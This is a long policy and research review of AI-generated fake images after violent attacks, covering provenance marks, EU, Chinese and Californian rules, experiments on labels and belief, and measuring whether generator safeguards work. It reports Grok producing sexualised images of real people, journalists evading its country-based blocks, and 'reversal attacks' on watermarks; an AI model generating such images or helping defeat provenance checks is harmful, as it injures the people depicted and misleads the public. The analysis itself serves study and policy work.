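Young and colleagues agree that metadata and watermarks each have serious limits, and recommend linking them. The maker signs a record, stores a copy, and puts an identification number in the picture's invisible watermark. If a platform strips the metadata, a detector can still read the number and retrieve the stored record, which holds details that would not fit in the watermark.

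For the Bondi hospital picture, such a system could have shown journalists that somebody had edited a photograph, and perhaps where. Young and colleagues want checking sites to highlight the edited area and, when possible, show thumbnails of the source pictures. An arrow pointing to the missing bandage would have been much harder to dispute than a notice that the file involved Google AI.

The September upload test supports the idea, since the signals read by Google's and OpenAI's tools survived when most others did not. But linking the two methods doesn't answer all the critics' objections, because a watermark can recover a lost record but can't make a validator reject a revoked certificate. Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, published its report three months before the critics published their analysis, so the report doesn't address their findings.

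Young and colleagues describe "reversal attacks", in which somebody manipulates the signals so that a real picture appears synthetic or a synthetic one appears real. An innocent edit can cause similar confusion, as with the AI-enhanced photograph of the American pilot in Kuwait. Young and colleagues therefore suggest that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that companies make weaker signals available to forensic investigators. This would reduce misleading screenshots but leave ordinary users with no result for many pictures.

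### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act puts the main duty on the companies that provide AI generators. Since August 2026, they have had to mark their output and make it detectable as AI-generated. According to *You Talkin' to Me*, a commentary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, existing systems got a four-month extension through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that EU lawmakers approved in June.

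The extension ended on 2 December, so the marking rule now covers older generators as well. A large company that breaks it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their upload test during the extension, so the results don't show how well the rule works now that it applies to everyone.

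The EU has also published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), it generally asks them to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, the two methods Microsoft recommends. Companies must also give people a way to read the marks. In August 2026, Indicator found detectors for only six of the thirteen companies it examined.

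The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) don't require companies to mark ordinary edits such as cropping and sharpening, but they do require a mark when removing an object changes a picture's meaning. Editing out the bandage in the Bondi hospital photograph would clearly need a mark. The "enhanced" image of Alex Pretti's shooting is harder to classify because the apparent sharpening also added invented details. Whether an edit needs a mark depends on its effect, which an enhancement tool can't easily detect.

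A hidden watermark doesn't satisfy the Act's separate rule on visibly disclosing deepfakes. The guidelines confirm that the rule's exemption for personal use covers individuals who share their deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity. A stricter earlier draft excluded a deepfake criticising a local politician because it could influence public debate, according to a summary by the law firm William Fry.

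Even the final version would not exempt someone who regularly earned money from posting deepfakes. The company whose generator they used must mark the picture whether or not the poster is exempt.

Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't require platforms to mark pictures that other people post. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve existing marks, but the Act doesn't penalise them for stripping metadata. So even when a generator company complies with the Act, a platform can delete the image's signed metadata within seconds.

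The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, requires platforms with over 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks to society. It lists prominent labels on realistic false images as one way to do so. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this measure isn't a direct obligation, though official guidance treats it as a clear expectation. It covers false images made with any tool, not just AI, so it would include the picture of the smiling Secret Service agents, whose expressions somebody may have altered with ordinary editing software.

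Since 2 December, the EU has also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Jarovsky explains that a company can break the ban even if its product has other purposes, provided that such images are a foreseeable result and safeguards are inadequate. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover. No equivalent ban covers an AI-generated picture of a wounded survivor having fake blood painted on. EU law on AI requires such a picture to be marked, but doesn't require AI systems to refuse to make it.

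### China and California

China regulates distribution as well as generation. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which used data collected in 2025, described China as the only country with nationwide rules requiring labels on all AI-generated content in public online spaces. Those rules leave less room for the gap between generator and platform that exists in Europe. But an accurate label doesn't make a false story acceptable to the Chinese authorities, as the case of the labelled Chongqing bridge video showed.

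California's AB 853, as passed in 2025, requires large platforms to detect standard provenance data and let users inspect it from 1 January 2027. It also forbids them from knowingly stripping that data where keeping it is technically feasible. If the platforms comply and extend the change beyond California, far more signed records should survive a repeat of the September upload test next year.

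## Experiments on what fake images and labels do to belief

Laws that require labels are based on the assumption that people will doubt a claim once they learn its picture was AI-generated. In most experiments a label lowers belief, usually by a modest amount, but it also changes how people judge the unlabelled posts around it. The evidence is weaker on how much a fake picture increases belief in a false claim, and on whether fakes make it much easier to dismiss real evidence.

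### What a picture adds to a false claim

*Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) compared false stories told in text, with an AI-generated image, or with real video taken out of context. The 982 American participants saw stories about flight MH370, the Malaysian airliner that vanished in 2014, and about the Russian invasion of Ukraine. For the airliner, credibility did not differ among the three versions. For Ukraine, participants found the out-of-context video more credible than the text or the AI image.

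The AI image did not persuade people more on either subject, which is some evidence against the idea that image models make false claims far more convincing. But the Ukraine footage was real video and the AI image was a fabricated still, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

Credibility ratings may also be a poor measure of whether a fake changes what people believe. *Beyond Credibility* describes an experiment in which 802 people saw the same politician deliver the same false message in a deepfake, a crudely edited video or a real video with a false context. Participants rated both fabricated videos low in credibility but still adopted the false belief. The deepfake also lowered their opinion of the politician.

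People tend to believe a false headline more when its picture looks realistic and seems to support it. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) showed 212 Americans 20 AI-generated pictures with false headlines and 20 real pictures with true ones. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how realistic each picture was, how strongly it supported its headline, and then how much they believed the headline. For the false headlines, each extra point of realism was associated with 0.36 points more belief, and each extra point of support with 0.29 points more.

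This may overstate the pictures' influence, because someone already inclined to believe a headline might rate its picture more generously. The experiment also had no text-only version, and the headlines avoided politics. Still, the result suggests that the average effect of AI pictures is a poor predictor of the effect of the Bondi make-up scene, which seemed to show the supposed fraud taking place.

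A photograph can make a claim more believable even when it provides no evidence for it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, cite experiments in which such photographs made trivia statements seem truer, and others in which images made both true and false headlines seem more accurate. If an image generator refuses to make a fake, the person who requested it might therefore still get part of the same benefit from any real photograph of the scene.

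### How much labels lower belief

*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, tested labels on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each user saw twelve mock posts, six with news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures, and judged whether the event in each picture had happened. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI pictures carried a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

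Both labels lowered belief by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. For "AI-generated", the drop was 0.27 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw the label was more sceptical than about 61% of those who didn't. The harsher label didn't lower belief any further, perhaps because the text beneath both labels mentioned AI. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare their result with an American experiment that Wittenberg and colleagues ran in December 2023. In that experiment, the effect was 0.14 standard deviations for "AI-generated" and 0.27 for "Manipulated".

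Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found a smaller benefit from labels. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU whether they believed the claims in 24 social media posts. When a false claim came with an AI picture, participants correctly rejected it 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% of the time without one. The label therefore changed the answers of about one in six people who would otherwise have believed the claim.

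Labels sometimes change how people think an image was made without changing what they think about the claim it illustrates. In the two experiments in *It Works When It Works*, labels on political images convinced people that humans had played a smaller part in making them. The labels did not affect people's belief that the images were true or their intention to engage with them. This may be reasonable, since an AI-generated image can illustrate something that happened.

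### How labels affect other posts

Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading AI pictures, so any label that made people more suspicious would have looked like a success. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also tested true claims with AI pictures, and both true and false claims with human-made pictures. When labels were present, participants believed fewer of the true claims that came with AI pictures and more of the false claims that came with human-made pictures. Participants seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false, and a missing label as a sign that it was true.

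The researchers also calculated how well participants could tell true claims from false ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Each person's score is the share of true claims they believe minus the share of false claims they believe, after each share is converted into a position on the bell curve. Someone who believed both kinds equally often would score 0. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. This roughly corresponds to believing 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and 40% and 25% with them. The drop was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), but there was no sign of the improvement that lawmakers hope for.

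Pawelczyk and colleagues also found that people who had seen labels trusted unlabelled pictures more, by 0.019 on the same scale from 0 to 1. The increase was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI pictures, though the increase for AI pictures could easily be due to chance.

Greater trust in real photographs is welcome when the captions are accurate, but it can also lead people to believe false captions. This is consistent with the increased belief in false claims that Höltervennhoff and colleagues observed. Miscaptioned images make up about 60% of those in the Community Notes data, so even a small increase in belief in them could cancel much of the benefit of labelling AI images.

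The effect of labels on belief in unlabelled fakes seems to be a smaller worry. Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on a third of the deepfakes in their searches about public risks, so there were two unlabelled fakes for each labelled one. Based on the German figures, the label would reduce belief in the labelled fake by 0.091 and increase belief in the other two by a total of 0.022. This estimate is rough because the experiment labelled half of the AI pictures, and people might react differently if labels were rarer.

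The largest of these studies, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, also reports side effects from labelling. In its two experiments, with 11,044 participants, labels reduced belief in political posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. Labelling only some AI pictures made the unlabelled content seem more authentic.

### Explicit warnings

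A stronger warning reduces a fake's influence more, but doesn't eliminate it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, told some participants before a video started that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". In their first two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, the video showed a fictional local official admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, with 223 people in Britain, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. The researchers made real and deepfake versions from the same scripts.

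The table gives the share of participants in the second and third experiments who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning that deepfakes exist | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
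| Influencer, real | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

When noise from a slot machine drowned out the official's confession, the share was only 10.4%. Against that baseline, the specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's influence. Some participants didn't believe the warning, but that explains only part of the remaining influence. In the first experiment, 53.8% of those who said they knew the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty.

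The groups in the table had only 34 to 60 people each. A more serious problem is that the official was invented for the experiment, and participants knew almost nothing about him beyond the video. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have accepted the confession as part of the story.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake video in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning again reduced belief in the accusation, but belief stayed higher than among people who saw no video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness was a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and this information together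 only halved the video's effect.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants hold on to the accusation because a warning leaves a gap in the story. If the politician wasn't driving, participants don't know who was. The label "AI-generated" doesn't fill that gap on its own. But if this explanation is right, corrections about victims could work better than these warnings did, because fact-checkers can often show what really happened, as they could with the television interviews after Bondi.

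### Correcting a belief afterwards

After participants had rated the headlines, Guo and colleagues told them which ones were false. Average belief in the false headlines then fell from 4.14 to 2.13 out of 10, and the realism of the pictures made little difference. However, the researchers had asked participants to base their new answers on the corrections, so the fall partly shows that participants had read and remembered them.

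Conversation with a chatbot may be more useful than a short correction against crisis actor claims, because believers usually have reasons that a short correction doesn't address. Rani and colleagues describe an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which people explained why they believed a conspiracy theory and a chatbot responded to those reasons. Belief fell by 22%, and the reduction lasted. In follow-up work, the effect disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without giving counterevidence. This is a problem in the first hours after an attack, when little evidence is available.

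Rani and colleagues tested whether such conversations also teach people to spot fakes. For a month, 67 people judged news pictures with headlines and discussed their answers with a chatbot that could search the web. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21% during the conversations. But by the fourth week, they did 15.3% worse at judging new items on their own than they had at the start.

That decline may be a sign of dependence on the chatbot, though each unaided test included only four new items, and the later ones could have been harder. The study probably also overstates the immediate benefit of chatbots, because the researchers first removed the six items that their system had misclassified. Nobody had screened out such errors for people who asked chatbots about the Bondi picture.

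### The liar's dividend

A person can benefit from the liar's dividend, a term that Alimardani and Rigot date to 2018, by claiming that a genuine recording is AI-generated or simply because people have come to doubt recordings in general.

Clark and Lewandowsky tested the first possibility by telling some participants that a real video was a deepfake. For the official's confession, the false warning cut the share who relied on the video from 89.7% to 65.8%. For the influencer's confession, average belief in her guilt fell only from 2.00 to 1.56 on a scale from −3 to 3, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.119). The warning also didn't convince people that her video was fake. That comparison included fewer than 120 people, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

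In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, which didn't mention the video, lowered average belief in the official's guilt from 2.18 to 1.49 when the video was real. Yet participants who saw the reminder were no more likely to call the video a deepfake. They apparently gave it less weight without deciding that it was false. The researchers therefore advise against general warnings. After an attack, a public campaign that only told people to beware of AI pictures could make survivors' photographs less convincing.

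It is unclear how far these results apply to victims. A politician caught on video has an obvious motive to deny the recording, so people may discount his denial. When a wounded survivor needs people to believe a recording, the person denying it is often a stranger whose motives are harder to see. The warnings in the experiments also seemed to come from the platform, which probably made them more persuasive than an anonymous post would be.

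People's existing distrust also matters. In May 2025 a video showed Palestinians cheering at an aid site run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which was backed by the United States and Israel. Many social media users dismissed the video as AI-generated, but the forensics specialist Hany Farid found no sign that it was. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the footage was real but deceptively framed, and that viewers had good reason to distrust the foundation. The dividend can arise without a liar when people reject a true picture because they distrust whoever published it. Deliberate forgers can encourage the same reaction, as with the Gaza patient's third leg.

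### Harm to the person in the picture

In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reports on a study in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the footage was fake, and fact-checks didn't undo all of the harm. A fake might do more harm to a survivor who isn't a public figure, because most people know nothing else about them. But viewers may also have more sympathy for someone who has just been shot than for a politician.

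Most of what is known about survivors' own experiences comes from testimony, such as that of the Sandy Hook families and Ostrovsky. Saeed Ismail, the displaced Gazan whose blanket people mistook for an AI error, spent hours insisting that he was a real person, according to Alimardani and Rigot. They also quote a human rights defender from Tigray, in Ethiopia, who said opponents "would edit pictures and videos" to discredit her. These accounts establish that the harm is real, but not how much of it the accusations would have caused without the pictures.

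Average belief is also a poor measure of danger to a victim. The edited hospital picture of Ostrovsky had nearly a million views. If one view in 10,000 had led to an abusive message, he would have received about 100. An experiment with 250 people in each group would probably not include anyone who would send one. A label could lower average belief by a quarter of a standard deviation without affecting the few people who send threats, especially if they believed the accusation before they saw the picture.

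### Survey answers and the first hours after an attack

The main labelling experiments paid people to look at each post and say whether it was true. People on social media typically spend only a few seconds on a post, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues note, and may never ask whether it is true. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning for at least five seconds before the video could start, while a platform label may be a few small words in a corner. Both differences probably make labels look more effective in experiments than they are on social media.

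Looking closely at a picture also seems to make people harder to fool. Guo and colleagues ran a second version of their experiment, with 150 people who didn't rate the pictures first. Their average belief in the false headlines was 4.41, compared with 4.14 among those who did, while belief in true headlines hardly differed. Someone scrolling quickly after an attack is probably more like the people who didn't rate the pictures, or even more credulous.

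The mock posts were also calmer than real ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues blurred the account names and toned down emotional captions, and Pawelczyk and colleagues left out likes and comments. After the Bondi attack, people saw the make-up picture with angry captions and tens of thousands of likes. Some people may also share a picture for fun while doubting it. Asking participants what they believe would not identify them, and asking whether they would share the picture would do so only if they answered honestly.

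In an emergency, people may also have to act before they know what to believe, whereas participants in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments could choose "impossible to say". During the attacks on Iran in June 2025, Israel issued vague or inaccurate evacuation notices for Tehran, some in the middle of the night during an internet blackout, and residents had to decide whether to leave their homes. According to Alimardani and Rigot, AI-generated alerts and forged official messages circulated alongside the real ones.

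## Would the false story have spread anyway?

Experimenters can show a false story to one group with a picture and to another group without it. After a real attack, only one version of events takes place. To find out whether a safeguard helped, researchers would have to compare that version with one in which the same people wanted to tell the same lie and the image model had no safeguard:

effect of the safeguard = outcome with it − outcome without it

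A safeguard's effect could be measured by the number of fakes, the share of people who believe them, the abuse victims receive, or the hours until a correction appears. A safeguard can improve one of these without changing the others. After the Bondi attack, Google's watermark probably sped up the correction, but the accusation continued.

Tests of refusals and watermarks don't measure any of these outcomes. A tester stops once a model refuses, but a forger might try something else. A readable watermark helps only if someone checks it before most of the audience has seen the picture.

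### Reasons to expect little change

If one image generator refuses a request, the person can use a rival service or an open-weight model, put a false caption on a real photograph, or make the accusation without a picture. Nobody appears to have measured how often people who fabricate evidence turn to these alternatives. The closest evidence concerns AI-generated sexual images of real people, which companies and lawmakers have tried harder to suppress.

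The people who make those images have moved several times. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that Reddit banned r/deepfakes, a forum with over 90,000 subscribers, in February 2018, and that many of its members moved to a site called MrDeepfakes. MrDeepfakes closed in May 2025, within a week of the US House of Representatives passing the Take It Down Act.

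Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied activity on 4chan and two other sites that host such images after the bill passed and MrDeepfakes closed. They used a method called synthetic control to estimate, from activity in each site's other pornographic categories, how many deepfake posts and requests there would have been without those events. On all three sites, the actual numbers stayed at or above the estimates. This is good evidence that activity moved elsewhere, but it doesn't give a substitution rate, because post counts don't show how many MrDeepfakes users gave up. Activity on one of the sites had also started rising before the bill passed.

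When a site bans an image tool, the tool can move to another site, just as people can. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models designed to imitate real people. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the technology news site 404 Media called the ban a major blow to the makers of non-consensual pornography. But 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on another platform, Hugging Face, where Civitai users had re-uploaded them.

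Unlike someone faking evidence after an attack, these communities have experienced members and no deadline. A crisis actor picture is most useful in the first day or two. These differences should make substitution less common after attacks. But the forger has more substitutes to choose from, because old footage can easily pass for a new attack. Tuquero reported that during the Iran war, X users presented a video of a 2015 chemical warehouse explosion in Tianjin, China, as footage of the fighting. Brookings also mentions video game clips.

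### Reasons to expect a difference

The best argument for safeguards is that many people will make a fake only if it is easy. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, describe how making a sexual deepfake used to take four steps:

1. Find a tool that could do it.
2. Obtain a picture of the target and upload it.
3. Generate the fake in private.
4. Post it somewhere else.

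Grok combined these steps, because it works inside X, where the target's photograph often already is, and publishes the result as a reply. Other apps could make such images before Grok offered image editing. But researchers estimated that Grok produced thousands of sexualised images an hour, and it seems unlikely that all of its users would otherwise have used those apps, so convenience probably made a difference. A refusal makes the process harder again, and people with a passing impulse may not bother.

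People who make fakes for a living also seem to like convenient tools. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed a creator who earned money through Meta and had learned partly from YouTube tutorials. In one that he shared, the instructor asks Google's Gemini for trending news, pastes a summary of the Iran war into the video editor CapCut, and uses ChatGPT for the thumbnail. All three tools come from well-known companies and none is specialised, but someone who already uses three services can quickly replace one of them.

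Even a short delay in making a fake could matter after an attack. A forger who needed another day to find a generator that allowed the image would post it when newsrooms were already publishing footage that contradicted it. Watermarks can also shorten the time it takes to expose a fake, as they did with the picture of the robbed couple in Paris.

A refusal may also spare the victim some harm even if it doesn't reduce the number of false posts. If the image generator had refused the Bondi forger's request and the forger had posted an unrelated photograph of a film set instead, there would have been just as many false posts, but Arsen Ostrovsky would not have seen his own face in the picture.

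### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these arguments combine. Suppose people make 100 attempts to create false pictures of an attack. Sixty begin at a guarded generator, one with filters and marks, which refuses half of them. In 70% of those 30 refused attempts, the person finds a substitute.

prevented = attempts × share at the guarded generator × refusal rate × (1 − substitution rate)

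= 100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 9

The other 91 attempts produce a picture. The guarded generator makes 30 of these pictures, and platforms label 18 of those 30. If pictures from other sources get no label, 73 of the 91 spread without being blocked or labelled.

If the substitution rate were 30%, the same filter would prevent 21 pictures instead of nine, and 61 would spread with neither defence. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

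| Change | Prevented | Labelled | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 18 | 73 |
| Substitution falls from 70% to 30% | 21 | 18 | 61 |
| Substitution falls from 70% to 60% | 12 | 18 | 70 |
| Refusals rise from 50% to 60% | 10.8 | 14.4 | 74.8 |
| Attempts at guarded generators rise from 60 to 70 | 10.5 | 21 | 68.5 |
| Labelling rises from 60% to 70% | 9 | 21 | 70 |

Substitution has the largest effect on how many fakes are prevented. A ten-point fall in substitution prevents three more pictures, while a ten-point rise in refusals prevents 1.8 more and ten more attempts at guarded generators prevent 1.5 more. Substitution is also the input with the least evidence. Persuading more companies to adopt safeguards does the most to reduce the number of pictures with neither defence.

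In the row for refusals, a stricter filter leads to more unlabelled fakes. If the generator refuses ten more people, three give up and seven get an unlabelled picture elsewhere. If it had complied, six of the ten pictures would have had a label and only four would not. A company could therefore improve its refusal rate while fact-checkers faced more pictures they couldn't trace. This doesn't mean that companies should make the pictures, because a label does little for the person shown in them.

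The starting assumptions are probably too favourable. Commercial generators fulfilled more than 70% of direct requests for false pictures in *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026). If they refused 30%, the filter would prevent only 5.4 pictures. The assumed labelling rate of 60% is close to the result of the September upload test, but only a third of the deepfakes that researchers found in circulation had labels. At that rate, platforms would label ten pictures instead of 18, and 81 would spread with neither defence.

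The calculation also gives every picture equal weight, although a few viral ones get most of the attention. Forgers who give up after one refusal may be the least committed to spreading their work, in which case few people would have seen most of the nine prevented pictures. But a substitute may also be less convincing than the picture the forger wanted, in which case a filter does some good even if the forger still posts something false.

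### Natural experiments and their problems

A natural experiment is a change that researchers didn't arrange but can use to compare outcomes with and without something. Three such changes look promising for studying safeguards.

#### New models

Chrysidis and colleagues found that notes about AI images on X often increase when a company releases a new model. But a release usually changes the quality, price and filters at once, so comparing counts before and after can't isolate the effect of the filters. At best, it shows whether making images easier to create leads to more fakes.

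News events also affect how often Community Notes mention AI. Brookings found that the share of notes mentioning it rose from 1.5% around the 2024 US election to between 7% and 8% in early 2026. The share surged after the Bondi attack in December 2025, less than a month after Google released Nano Banana Pro, and either event could have caused the increase. The measure is also loose because the search terms included "bot" and "bots".

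The supply of genuine pictures can change the number of false ones. When Israel struck Tehran in June 2025, the Iranian fact-checkers at Factnameh expected the usual old images with new captions and at first found none. They wrote in an article for EDMO that there was "no vacuum to fill" because residents had posted so much graphic footage of their own. A researcher who compared that attack with a poorly filmed one might credit a safeguard for a difference in false images that was due to the amount of real footage.

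#### OpenAI's watermark

OpenAI started adding SynthID watermarks to its images in May 2026, while several competitors did not. Researchers could compare how long fact-checkers took to correct fakes made with OpenAI's tools before and after the change, and account for other trends by making the same comparison for a generator that doesn't watermark its images.

OpenAI's pictures from before the May watermark are hard to identify. Fact-checkers could recognise some from signed metadata, but many copies had lost it. After May, the number of fakes attributed to OpenAI could therefore rise sharply even if people made no more of them. The earlier sample would also contain a larger share of crude fakes that people could identify without a watermark, and those may be quicker to correct. Faster corrections after May could also come from the new image model OpenAI had released a month earlier, or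 from the public checking tool it launched on the same day as the watermark.

#### Grok's new restrictions

The restrictions on Grok in January 2026 are the closest thing to a test of stricter filters, but xAI made several changes within a week. On 9 January, users on X had to start paying to make images, while Grok's separate app remained free (Bloomberg, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026). On 14 January, X announced measures to stop Grok undressing real people (Kapoor, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, 2026). Some of the blocks depended on the user's country, and TechSpot (2026) cited tests in which journalists in Britain could still make sexualised edits that were supposed to be blocked there.

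Fontana and colleagues sampled public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March. Grok made an image in about 50,000 of them, and roughly 3% of those produced a sexualised image of a real person. Nearly a quarter of the people targeted were private individuals. The restrictions didn't end the abuse. Whether they reduced it is unknown, because the study has no sample from before January and the earlier estimates count images per hour rather than the share of conversations.

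X's own records might allow a better comparison. The payment requirement applied to every kind of image, but the editing restriction applied only to sexualised ones. If the number of sexualised images fell much more than the number of other edited pictures of real people, the restriction probably caused the extra drop. But the public scandal and several investigations might have deterred some users even without a filter. The comparison would also have to end before the Iran war began on 28 February, because the war created new demand for false pictures.

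### Payments to people who post fakes

Some defences work whichever generator a forger used. Platforms can stop paying for false pictures, correct them sooner, or remove them when somebody complains. Stopping payments could be powerful if money is the main motive, since a person who makes fakes for income has no reason to switch tools when the income stops.

The sums are substantial for some creators. The BBC investigated a network, largely in Pakistan, that posted AI-generated pictures of invented Holocaust victims on Facebook. One account holder claimed to have earned $20,000 from Meta's scheme and others, but the BBC could not verify this. Another creator, who didn't make Holocaust pictures, estimated that a page with 300,000 followers could earn $1,000 a month if its content appealed to audiences in Britain, the United States and Europe. He thought views from the West were worth eight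 times as much per post as views from Asia. Such payments give people in distant countries a financial reason to fake pictures of an attack in London or Sydney.

These pictures made real evidence of the Holocaust easier to dismiss, although they weren't Holocaust denial. The Auschwitz Memorial told the BBC that people had begun saying that genuine photographs on its Facebook page were AI-generated.

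On 3 March 2026, early in the Iran war, X announced that it would suspend creators from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing it, and permanently if they did it again. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) called the policy "notably narrow". 404 Media (2026) pointed out that it only stops the payments, so the videos can still be posted. The Bondi make-up picture would have been exempt because it was a still image and the attack wasn't an armed conflict. Real footage with a false caption is also exempt, so a creator could switch from AI videos to old war clips without breaking the rule.

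*AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*, an Agence France-Presse report by Chopra, Dubey and Pestre, found that fakes about the war were still plentiful on X a week later. An AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa in flames had more than two million views, and the paid-for account that posted it ignored a request from X's head of product to label it. X didn't answer when the agency asked how many accounts it had suspended from the programme. A week is too short to judge the rule, especially while the war was increasing demand for such videos. Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech called the rule a "reasonable countermeasure" in principle but doubted that X could enforce it reliably, because enforcement depends on metadata, which can be removed, and on Community Notes, which are relatively rare.

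Payment rules also don't affect people who aren't paid. Spring, in *Anti-immigration AI videos traced to overseas fakers, BBC finds*, spoke to people behind AI videos that show Britain in decline. One was paid through Instagram and posted "for the sake of engagement". The makers of an account with more than 20 million views denied earning anything from it and described a political goal. Their denial is hard to check, but a man in the West Midlands who coordinated with similar accounts also said his goal was political. Some viewers share that goal and don't need the videos to be real. One commented, "It's probably AI but the fact is that he is right about everything."

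Platforms can close such accounts, but they often seem to act only after a journalist contacts them. Full Fact recorded more than 380,000 reactions to posts from British-sounding Facebook pages, most of which used fake AI images and were run from Vietnam. Meta removed some of the pages after BBC Wales contacted it and others after Full Fact did. In the Holocaust case, Meta told the BBC that the fake pictures hadn't broken its content rules. It removed the pages for impersonation and for trading in pages.

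### Faster notes and takedown duties

Corrections also work if they arrive early, whatever tool was used to make the image. Chrysidis and colleagues cite X's internal tests from the pilot period, in which people who saw a note on a post were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost it. A later study of the full system found no significant reduction in engagement, probably because the notes came too late.

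Timing could explain both results. Suppose a note cuts later reposts by 30%. If it appears after 80% of the reposts have already happened, it reduces the total by only 6%. If it appears after the first 20%, it reduces the total by 24%. Publishing notes four times as quickly might therefore reduce reposts more than making the notes twice as persuasive.

Volunteers have difficulty responding quickly on demand. Only about 11.5% of proposed notes are ever published, according to a study that Chrysidis and colleagues cite. Brookings points out that a company can move its own staff to an emergency but can't control how many volunteers turn up. For the first day after an attack, platforms could keep a small paid team who could attach provisional notices while the volunteers vote. This team would also make mistakes, and a notice wrongly calling a survivor's real photograph fake would be worse than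 no notice.

A legal duty to remove fakes would give victims something to enforce. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, promptly after a complaint. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence of takedowns on the sites they studied, but their data end in September 2025, several months before regulators started enforcing the Act. Their results therefore reflect the law's effect as a warning and the closure of one site, and don't show how well enforced takedowns work.

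How a platform handles complaints probably matters as much as the law. Fontana and colleagues describe an audit in which Qiwei and colleagues reported intimate images to X. Reports of non-consensual sexual content led to no removals in three weeks. But copyright complaints about such content quickly got it removed, so X evidently could act fast when it had a strong enough reason.

Extending the duty to fabricated evidence would be harder. A moderator can usually see that a picture is sexual, but has to investigate whether a wound is real. People who believe a survivor is an actor could report the genuine photographs, and a platform facing fines might remove them to be safe. A narrower duty could avoid much of this problem by applying only when the person in the picture complains and supplies the original. It would have fit both Bondi fakes, though even a 48-hour deadline would have left them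 online while they spread.

### A study that would settle the question

An AI image company could test a new safeguard on some users without removing existing protections from anyone. For example, the safeguard could be a filter that blocks requests to add or remove wounds, blood or bandages in realistic photographs of people. After each attack that met a definition written in advance, the company would switch the filter on for a randomly chosen half of its accounts and keep the existing rules for the other half.

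To measure substitution, an independent team would need to know which photographs users had uploaded before a refusal. It could then search social media over the next three days for false pictures based on the same photographs. The team would hold digital fingerprints of the photographs instead of the users' names. If it followed 100 refusals and found a substitution rate of 70%, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, which is easily small enough to distinguish 70% from 30%.

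Splitting the accounts wouldn't reveal the effect on belief or abuse, because everyone can see the pictures that the unrestricted half makes. For those outcomes, several companies would have to switch the filter on together for some attacks and not for others, again at random. Researchers would then compare four things:

- the number of false posts in a random sample of everything people posted about the attack, including miscaptioned photographs and accusations without a picture
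- belief in the false story, from surveys in the first week
- abusive messages received by victims who had agreed to take part
- the hours until the first accurate correction, and the share of views that came before it

The random sample of posts is essential. Susser and colleagues suggest counting watermarks, which would take less work but would mislead researchers here. If the filter led forgers to switch to tools that add no watermark, the number of watermarked fakes would fall even if the total number of fakes stayed the same, and the filter would appear to have worked.

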